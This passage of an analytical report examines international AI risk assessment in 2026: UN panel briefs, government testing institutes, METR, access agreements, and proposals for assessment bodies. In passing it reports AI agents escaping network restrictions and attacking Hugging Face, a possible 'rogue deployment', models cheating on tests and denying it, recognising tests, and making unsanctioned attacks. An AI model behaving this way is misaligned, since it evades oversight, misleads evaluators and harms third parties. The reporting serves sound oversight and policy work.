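Other outlets reported the assessment as a demand, although the brief makes no recommendations. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options for decision-makers. The UN's own news service ran a story, reprinted by Global Issues, under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The story also dated the hack of Hugging Face "between May and July", but that attack took place within a few days in July, and the earlier activity was inside OpenAI. In China, Sina's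 *联合国：不必等风险完全厘清，各国应提前管控AI智能体* (2026) reported that the UN wanted countries to control AI agents without waiting to understand the risks fully. That is one possible answer to the evidence dilemma, which the panel had left to governments to resolve.

The Security Council met to discuss AI on September 23, two days after the brief. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) cited a French official as saying that Bengio would speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The planned speakers therefore included the heads of both the company that had lost control of its agents and the company those agents had attacked.

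Bengio told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. He also called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

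In June Bengio had ruled out recommendations from the panel. He is free to make his own, and a scientist who believes the danger is imminent can hardly be expected to keep quiet about remedies. But diplomats who received the brief on Monday and heard its co-chair ask for licences on Wednesday had little reason to distinguish his proposal from the panel's findings. A co-chair without a public position on licensing could have presented the findings instead, and Bengio could have spoken for himself at another time.

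Incident reporting drew the widest support. The panel had observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Altman also asked for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents, Xinhua reported, while Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Governments disagreed more than the speakers did. The United States rejected international controls, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The brief had suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the Council's main business, but the Council does not appear to have made any decision as a result.

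The panel promised to post updated versions of the brief on the same web page and to list the earlier ones there. At the end of September the page had only the September 21 version, and by early December the panel seems to have published neither a revision nor a second brief. It now has more evidence to consider, including OpenAI's six further incidents and the AI Security Institute's October findings. It could also name OpenAI in the sentence about overlooked security practices, a correction that requires no new evidence.

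## Government institutes and independent testers as sources of evidence

The UN panel could publish its brief on the Hugging Face breach quickly because METR had already investigated the attack. International panels review research but rely on others to test the models. Government institutes in a few countries and a handful of nonprofits do much of this testing. Nearly all of them need a company's permission to test a model before its release.

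### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the government's science department and has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its staff try to get models to break into computer networks, help with chemical or biological weapons, or sabotage safety research. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that they have found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Evaluators in several other countries use the institute's free testing software, Inspect.

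UK AISI published the first public overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, two years after testing began. Some of the institute's findings are awkward for companies that cooperate with it. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (shared code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

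The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties now include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

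CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with few or no safeguards so that testers could see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed its defences.

Very little of this work is public. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The model assessments NIST has listed since then all appear to be of Chinese systems. One likely reason is that an American company can negotiate over what the government publishes about its unreleased model, while anyone can test a Chinese model once its developer has put it online.

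### Kimi K3, from access to publication

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own machines, by July 27. The British and American institutes published the results of their joint test on July 23, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

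The assessment mentions no agreement with Moonshot. The testers ran only some of their usual tests because of the model's "hosting setup", which they did not explain. They may have been unwilling to send secret test questions to a server they did not control.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model is told where each flaw is and has to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

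The other was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

One success in ten attempts shows that Kimi K3 can carry out the attack, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. NIST therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack.

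The main finding was that Kimi K3 was well behind the American models in maximum ability. The testers had switched off the American models' main safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal choosing between the public versions might therefore find the gap much smaller, or even reversed.

The institutes published their scores, the number of attempts and the main limitations within a week of the model's release. They did not name the American models behind the averages in the text, and they published no records of individual attempts. Some of the benchmarks were private. Anyone with the weights could check the ExploitBench result, but would probably have to trust the institutes' account of the network attack.

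This was good work for one week, and the institutes rightly called it preliminary. The finding is convenient for the US government, since CAISI's duties include assessing how the United States is doing in international competition. It is easier for a third country to believe because the work had British co-authorship and used a public benchmark.

### Agreement, request or law

| Basis of access | Example | Main weakness |
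|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | UK AISI's arrangements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Microsoft | The company can stop cooperating |
| Government request | The White House asking for early access to new models | The terms can stay secret |
| Law | The EU's AI Act | It is slow to pass and may not reach models kept abroad |
| Public release | Kimi K3 | The results come too late to affect the release |

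Government institutes first gained access to companies' models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the earliest American ones, in which Anthropic and OpenAI promised the institute access to major new models before and after release. In return, companies get free expert testing and can tell customers that a government has examined the product.

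Such agreements can be fragile. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure first, and gave the reason "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the British.

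On October 11 *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. It probably lasted longer for Anthropic's models.

The American reason was sensible but incomplete. If a new model is very good at finding flaws, the first government to use it can repair its own systems before anyone else knows about the flaws. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software and needed the repairs just as much. The episode also showed that a company's goodwill is not enough, because a third party outside the agreement can suspend it.

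A government request can be hard to distinguish from an order when a company hopes for government contracts. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, described officials deciding in July which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

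Testers' access to models would be more secure if the law required it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. Britain has no such law, and UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. The campaign group Secure AI Now, which published *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, wants the US Congress to make outside evaluation compulsory.

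Legally requiring companies to give testers access has drawbacks too. A company under compulsion may do only the legal minimum, whereas a willing one might provide a version without safeguards and an engineer to explain it. A British law would also have been hard to apply to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. An American law would matter far more for models made in the United States.

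### The framework that the White House kept secret

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the order works. National security officials choose the tests and a threshold. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary. The order gives no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

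White House officials finished their framework for testing AI models by their August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

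The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law. In September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

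Governments have good reasons to keep some details of their AI tests secret. A hacking test may include software vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet. Developers who knew the questions could train their models to pass, and foreign intelligence services would learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the US government most.

None of these reasons requires hiding the whole framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large AI companies have seen it and open-source developers mostly have not. The secrecy therefore also gives the biggest firms an advantage over smaller rivals. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

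The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have secure buildings and cleared staff and take no money from AI developers. The tests would stay classified, but independent experts could check them for errors.

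A secret assessment helps other countries very little, even if it is accurate. Suppose American testers find that a new model can break into the control software of power stations. They can warn American power companies and use the 30 days to repair the software. A minister in Portugal, where power stations might use the same software, hears only that the model is late. She can't tell whether the delay was caused by a danger to her own power grid or by a paperwork problem.

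She could ask Washington and, as an ally, might get an answer, but she could not check it. Neither could the UN panel or the people who write the International AI Safety Report, who need evidence that they can cite and others can examine. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the American assessment might be credible and relevant to the officials who can read it but have no legitimacy elsewhere.

Canada's institute has proposed a better compromise, which it calls selective disclosure. Evaluators would publish the purpose and method of a test and withhold only details that would help an attacker or spoil the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the proposal. The Kimi K3 assessment came fairly close to selective disclosure, which suggests that the American government could publish a good deal about its framework without much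 risk.

### Ten members and three joint tests

The Canadian proposal came out of an international network of testing institutes, founded in 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

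The network had run three joint tests by July 2025. In one of the earlier tests, described in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), members checked whether models followed safety rules in different languages. The third and largest, reported in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. Britain led the part on hacking. The listed participants did not include the United States.

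The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The highest rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise that tested only conversation, the highest rates were around 99%. The exercises used different models and topics, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a drop of that size suggests that a model can respond safely in conversation and still act unsafely when it carries out tasks as an agent.

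The participants also found two ways their tests could mislead. They had two other AI models judge the agents' behaviour, then had people check the verdicts. One AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers 23% of the time and the other 28%. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient, so an institute that relied on them alone would have reported the agents as safer than people found them. In the hacking tests, the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

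This was much more useful to other testers than to governments choosing what to buy, because the network did not name the models. A Kenyan ministry that had helped fund the work could not have learned from the report which product to avoid.

The network of institutes covers 35 of the 193 UN member states, counting every EU member. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America or the Middle East. China and India are also outside the network, though both have researchers who can test models themselves. Most of the other absent countries would struggle to do this because they lack computing power and agreements with developers, and specialists are expensive. By 2022, more than 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*.

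Smaller institutes can do work that larger ones would find hard to do well. In the agent test, Kenya's institute contributed new tasks, translated others and checked the results in Swahili. France's institute advises testers with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to start with a cheap version of the test.

Members want different things from the network. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Every government promotes its own interests to some extent, but doing so makes the network less clearly suited to judging American companies.

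### What a good score leaves open

In July 2026 UK AISI checked five advanced models for cheating on its hacking tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five had cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A cheating model can score well without having the skill the test is supposed to measure, so testers have to read the record of how it got each answer.

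Scores can also be too low if testers limit agents to too few tokens (chunks of text). The network's 2025 exercise allowed agents 2.5 million tokens for each hacking task, and doubling the limit brought almost no extra successes. A year later, the institutes gave Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for the network attack. UK AISI has found that raising such limits changes which tasks newer agents can solve, so a low limit that barely affected results in 2025 could now make a dangerous model look safe.

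Models increasingly recognise tests, which limits what a good result proves, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published its own alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra.

Testing can itself cause harm. After Mythos 5 acted against real people during a British test, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed its test design, then resumed most of the work around the end of September. For part of September, Britain was running fewer of its most important tests while losing access to some of the newest models.

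### METR and Epoch AI

METR has had more access inside AI companies than most governments have. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored those models.

METR concluded, as summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), that the AI agents it assessed plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A few months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An official who had read METR's assessment would have been less surprised by the attack, though the attack doesn't prove that the assessment was right in detail.

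METR got this access on the companies' terms. It wrote a private report for each company, and each could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to METR's announcement, which backlist reposted as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR gave the same assurance about redactions that it later gave in its breach report. Readers have to trust that assurance, but a false one would be risky for METR because staff at four competing companies know what they asked it to remove.

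The terms were stricter when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without safeguards and access to its raw written reasoning, which outsiders rarely get. Even with METR's disclosure, readers cannot tell whether METR had no further criticisms or left some out because OpenAI objected.

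METR also admitted that its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the "time horizon", depended heavily on its own choices in analysing the results. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Even a more stable estimate can be very rough. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a best estimate of 162 minutes, with a nearly fivefold range from 75 to 350 minutes. A newspaper that printed only the best estimate would leave out this uncertainty.

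METR accepts free access and computing from companies, as it did for the breach investigation, but says it takes no payment for its evaluations. A company that disliked its findings could still refuse it access next time. METR is partly protected by working with several competitors at once, because a company that refused access while its rivals granted it would look as if it had something to hide.

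Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, depends less on companies' permission because it mostly uses models that are already on sale. It collects scores from many benchmarks, runs some tests itself and tracks how fast AI is improving. But it usually cannot test a model early enough to affect the release, and it knows little about how companies use their models internally.

OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, the mathematics test that the UN panel cites as evidence of rapid progress. Epoch disclosed this funding, and OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions, only after OpenAI announced a record score on the test in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about these arrangements. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and explained that its contract had delayed the disclosure. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to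 train on the problems, and that it was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check the scores independently.

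## Proposals for a permanent system of international assessment

Nobody has promised a third edition of the International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel has a lasting mandate but depends on a few donors. Researchers and technology executives have been designing more permanent systems of assessment since 2023, before either body existed. Events since then have tested some of their arguments.

### Two plans for a climate panel of AI

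Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group that included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They worried that some dangers may call for international action before any harm occurs, but that experts disagreed so much about where AI was heading that governments had no common starting point. A commission could bring the experts together and establish what they did agree on.

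Ho and colleagues had doubts about the commission they proposed. Research on advanced AI was thin compared with the 14,000 scientific papers behind a recent climate assessment, so the commission might have to encourage more by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. Governments might also nominate its experts, as they do for the climate panel, and AI lacked a scientific discipline robust enough to withstand the political pressure. They concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build a consensus, and that less formal panels might respond faster. Four months later, Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which is much closer to the less formal model.

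In October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out a rival plan. Its seven backers included Amodei of Anthropic and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman (2023), writing with Schmidt, blamed the state of the debate on lawmakers' "basic lack of understanding" of AI. The panel would tell them which models existed, what each could do and where the technology might be in three years.

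Like the climate panel, the panel proposed by Suleyman and colleagues would not do original research or propose policy. Unlike the climate panel, it would not include governments. Scientists would run it "rather than political appointees or diplomats", which would make it quicker, but no government would have endorsed its findings. Companies would report to the panel voluntarily, and it would protect their trade secrets. The panel was also meant to help produce measures of AI progress where none existed, which is hard to do without original research.

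Suleyman and Amodei both ran AI companies at the time, and a body that collected information but could not regulate would have suited them, though it might still have been useful. The more a panel relies on confidential company data, the less outsiders can check its conclusions, and the proposal did not explain how to deal with that. It also left funding, governance and international support for later discussion.

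### The case for two reports

By August 2024 the interim International AI Safety Report was out and governments were negotiating over a UN panel. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which argued that no single body could do everything people wanted from an assessment.

A report that covers only the risks of advanced AI will frustrate countries that are more afraid of missing out on the technology. Adding the subjects they care about makes the report slower and gives governments more to argue over. Peer-reviewed research is the most reliable evidence, but companies usually hold the newest results. Officials who help to write a report are more likely to accept it, but they may also weaken it.

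Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, which scientists and governments would write together, much as they do in the climate panel. Negotiating this report would also be valuable because the same officials would go on to take part in other international talks and make policy at home. Independent academics would publish a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would have no say over the answers.

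The narrow report needed a permanent host to replace Britain. The OECD had the best record of producing technical reports every year, but its 38 members are mostly rich countries, and it probably could not include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a nongovernmental federation of scientific bodies, was more independent and inclusive, but it often raises money project by project and might carry less weight with companies. The network of government testing institutes had the expertise, and it got the top rating for withstanding political disputes because its members were few, friendly and focused on technical work.

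That last rating now looks too favorable, because in September 2026 the White House interrupted the British institute's access to new models, even though the United States and Britain both belong to the network.

Much of the evidence would still have to come from companies. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the government institutes, could collect confidential data and remove sensitive details before passing it on. METR did roughly this after the Hugging Face breach, under terms agreed with OpenAI for that one investigation.

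Under the proposal, the two reports would be linked but independent. The UN could formally request the narrow report every year, and the two could share some advisers, but neither should have to wait for the other or match its findings. A good outside report could also influence the UN without a formal link, as did the 2006 Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government.

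### A council of governments over the experts

In April 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a single body intended to combine speed and government support. Trager had also worked on the Commission on Frontier AI and the two-report proposal.

An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write an annual report. No member could be a current employee of a government or company, or earn significant consulting income from one. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 other experts, would supply material on AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use in development. Up to three members of each group could have ties to industry. Companies would also have an advisory council, which could add a footnote to the report if its members were unanimous.

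The finished report would go to a council of 40 governments, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. Any government could add a footnote of dissent. Changing the text, or approving it without consensus, would take a two-thirds majority.

If all 40 governments vote, approval takes 27 votes. Unlike in the climate panel, no single country could hold up a report, but 14 together could refuse to approve it. A more serious problem is that 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding over the experts' objections. The scientists who write the climate panel's reports can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Morse and colleagues did not give their committee that right, though it would be easy to add.

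Governments chose a different structure for the UN panel in August 2025. It has 40 individual experts and no council, so no government can change its text.

### Who collects the data

A month later, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University turned to a more practical problem in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. A database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already listed about 1,600 risks from AI. Unless the UN panel measured risk in the same way each year, nobody could tell whether policies were reducing it. She described four ways in which international bodies divide the work:

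- The UN collects and analyses data for the whole world. Her main example is the climate panel, although it relies on published research.
- The UN assesses each country, as it does to identify places at risk of famine.
- Governments assess themselves and report to the UN, as they do on epidemics.
- The UN publishes data and leaves governments to analyse it.

Fournier-Tombs expected the panel to start with a global assessment and suggested adding national ones later. Observatories run by the OECD or UNESCO could do the national assessments, which would spare the panel much of the work.

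National reports would show well how AI affects people. Kenya's health ministry can find out how many hospitals use an AI model and whether it misreads Swahili. But it can't find out whether the model hides dangerous abilities during tests, because the developer is abroad and controls access. In an epidemic, by contrast, a country's own doctors see the patients. For the risks of advanced AI, self-assessment would produce useful information only from the very few countries where developers are based, and those countries would have the most reason to understate the risks.

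### The designs compared

| | Commission on Frontier AI | International Panel on AI Safety | Two reports: UN | Two reports: experts | Oxford plan | Data options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Unsettled; perhaps governments | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | UN secretary-general proposes, council approves | As in the UN panel |
| Who approves the text | Unsettled; perhaps governments | Experts | Scientists and governments | Independent academics | Council, by two-thirds | As in the UN panel |
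| Frequency | Unsettled | Regular | Every few years | At least yearly | Yearly, plus half-yearly group reports | Yearly |
| Scope | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Capabilities, safety and security | Wide range of risks and benefits | Risks of advanced AI | Risks, effects, access and development | Global risks, then national ones |
| Industry's role | Unsettled | Supplies experts and information | Unsettled | Consulted by the writers | Advisory council and a few group members | Not discussed |
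| Access to company data | Unsettled | Voluntary reports, kept confidential | Partly through the expert report | Through intermediaries | Regular meetings with companies | Not discussed |
| Funding | Unsettled | Stable, from an unnamed source | Unsettled | Long-term, through a host | Unsettled | Not discussed |

None of the proposals specifies who would pay for the panel. None gives the panel a right to see company data either, so it would depend on companies' goodwill, as the existing bodies do. These gaps matter more than the differences in structure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change ran short of money in 2026 even though it has elaborate rules and nearly every government is a member.

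### How the two-report argument has held up

The two reports that now exist are not the two that Pouget and colleagues recommended. They wanted governments to help write the UN report, but the UN panel is a purely scientific process, the kind they warned could dilute the treatment of AI risk without winning governments' support.

The warning about dilution has not come true so far. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach was about as fast and narrow as anyone had hoped the expert report would be. The drawback of this speed is that, as Oweke notes, thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

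The warning about support seems to have held up better. The United States voted against the panel, and no government has had to agree to its findings. But the Carnegie plan might not have won much more support, because a government that rejects the whole panel probably wouldn't have stayed to negotiate the text.

The two reports also overlap much more than the plan intended. Both come out every year and cover what advanced AI can do and whether safeguards work. The UN panel's report has more on inequality and human rights, but the two contain much of the same evidence on advanced AI.

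Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the other. Pouget and colleagues expected some scientists to work on both and thought this would help. That is reasonable for a dozen contributors among a hundred, but much less so for a chair. Suppose each of two panels has a 20% chance of missing an important new danger. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the panels share a leader, contacts and sources, both might miss it nearly 20% of the time, and the second panel would add very little protection.

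### One body or two

Merging the International AI Safety Report with the UN panel's report would save experts' time. Few scientists know this field well and are willing to write or review hundreds of pages for little reward. The International AI Safety Report has a large team of specialist writers and a secretariat of 14 people, while the UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks. A merger would give the UN panel technical help from these staff, and give the International AI Safety Report, which Britain backs, a lasting mandate and the approval of 117 governments. Small delegations would have one document to study instead of two.

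The Oxford plan would make Britain's AI Security Institute vice-chair of the working group on risk. Pouget and colleagues wrote that a UN-led scientific report would probably be the best choice if only one process were possible.

The best reason to keep both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel is that either could fail. The report depends on British money and on the AI summits, which have announced hosts until 2028 but still rely on informal rules and an ad hoc secretariat (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2026). The UN panel could lose its donors, or face a new secretary-general who cares less about it. Another reason is that a merged report would probably exclude military uses of AI, as the UN panel does.

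American companies might also be less willing to help a UN body that their government opposes. Five of the largest reviewed the latest International AI Safety Report, which the US government did not endorse, but reviewing a British-backed report is a smaller political risk.

On balance, merging the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report now would be a mistake, because international assessment would then depend on one young institution that has not yet published its rules. But the present arrangement wastes much of the benefit of having two. Bengio should give up one of his two chairs, and the UN panel could cite the International AI Safety Report for most technical findings and spend the time saved on what those findings mean for countries with no AI industry.

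The two teams should work separately on a few important questions. Before either team published, each could rate the same five claims without seeing the other's answers. One claim might be that current safety tests reliably detect dangerous abilities. A minister would then have a real second opinion where the teams agreed, and reasons worth reading where they didn't. This would take a few days a year.

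### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Any assessment, merged or not, needs evidence from inside the companies. Two political initiatives from November 2026 might supply more of it.

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and invited more to join. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had grown to nine governments, including Britain and Japan, but had only nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported on November 10 that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not.

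The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. This is the most useful promise for assessors because they could then compare models without asking each company separately. The text does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives METR access can continue to do so, and one that seldom admits outsiders can argue that it is following its existing practice. A separate passage commits all signatories to comply with safety standards under national authorities, with independent evaluation, but this has little force in a country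 without such standards. Stanciuc reported complaints from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing information and classifying incidents in the same way, and will explore whether a joint mechanism would help. But the wording covers "precursor signals of serious harm", which could make a difference. OpenAI's agents had been bypassing network restrictions since May 2026. If the company had noticed and reported this at the time, the UN panel could have included it in the report it published on July 1, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face.

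Britain's plan is less developed. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, the prime minister was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" by September. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that he wanted the G20, a forum of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four parts:

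- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

The parts on incidents and independent checks would help assessors most, provided the final text specified which incidents count, how many days a company has to report them, and whether the experts can see models before release. The announcement included none of these details. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no institute of their own.

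Britain will be asking other governments to accept duties that it has not written into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before a dedicated AI bill. This order makes some sense, because a British law would have limited reach over companies in California. But a government that had already passed a reporting rule could show other governments that it works.

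Britain's many roles also raise doubts about its impartiality as a broker. It pays for much of the International AI Safety Report, tests the models, has signed the Paris Call and will propose the standards. Bengio is in a similar position because LawZero, the nonprofit whose scientific work he leads, endorsed the Paris Call. If the UN panel later assesses whether such declarations work, he should leave that part to others.

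### Without Washington, or with Beijing

American absence would harm the designs in different ways. A body whose text governments approve by consensus loses much of its purpose if the United States, which has the most influence over leading developers, stays away. If the United States joins, it can block the text. The Oxford plan avoids this veto, and Morse and colleagues wanted a norm that leading AI countries sit on the council. The United States could still refuse to stand for election, or dismiss any report that 27 other governments had approved.

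The International AI Safety Report has shown that a panel of independent experts can work without American approval. But such a panel needs American companies' cooperation to work well, and the White House's request in September showed that their cooperation with foreigners can stop at short notice. The proposed International Panel on AI Safety would have been the most vulnerable to such a stop, because voluntary company reports were central to it.

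The report would lose less evidence if China were absent, because testers can examine many of the best Chinese models as soon as they are public, as they did with Kimi K3. Outsiders still know little about unreleased Chinese models or what happens inside the companies, and Chinese scientists could help with both. China voted for the UN panel, so a UN report is the easiest for it to join. A report hosted by the network of testing institutes would exclude China. If governments negotiated the text, China and the developing countries it often sides with would probably press for more coverage of access to AI and less of its dangers.

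Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China, both G20 members. To win that support, the compact will probably have to remain voluntary. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026) interprets the US endorsement of the Delhi summit declaration as a sign that the country may accept nonbinding cooperation while opposing formal global governance. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined the talks in Paris but did not sign.

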